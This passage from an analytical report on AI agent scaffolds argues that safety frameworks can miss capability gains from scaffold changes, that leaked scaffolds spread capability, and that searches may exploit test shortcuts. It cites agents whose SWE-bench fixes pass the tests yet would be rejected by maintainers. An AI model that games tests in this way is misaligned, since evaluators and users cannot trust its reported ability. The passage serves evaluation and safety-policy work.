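A search is worth adding if the tasks have a structure that ready-made scaffolds don't exploit. The testers would then have to run it on separate practice tasks. Otherwise the search might find shortcuts in the test itself, and the score would overstate the model's ability instead of understating it.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that current safety frameworks call for testing models with good scaffolds but schedule new tests around training. A company could therefore test a model, improve its scaffold for six months and never test the combination. The researchers recommend tracking changes to the scaffold as well as to the model. Retesting after every small edit would be impractical, but a company could rerun a short set of tasks regularly and repeat the full test if the score rose by more than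 a set amount.

Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Since a scaffold doesn't affect the loss, a better scaffold could make an agent considerably more capable without bringing it closer to a loss limit. The other measurements would therefore have to include tests of complete agents.

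Developers also can't assume that theirs will be the only scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that a wide range of people could enhance a frontier model after its release, because doing so costs so little compared with training. Gundlach and colleagues add that scaffolds can leak, as the code behind Claude Code did in March 2026. A leaked scaffold that only suits Claude is of limited use to someone without access to Claude, but one that helps most models could make many agents more capable at once.

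Benchmark scores can also make an agent look more useful than it is. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' fixes that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. A search that scores agents only on those tests does not penalize such fixes, so it could raise the pass rate by several points without producing any more fixes that a maintainer would accept.
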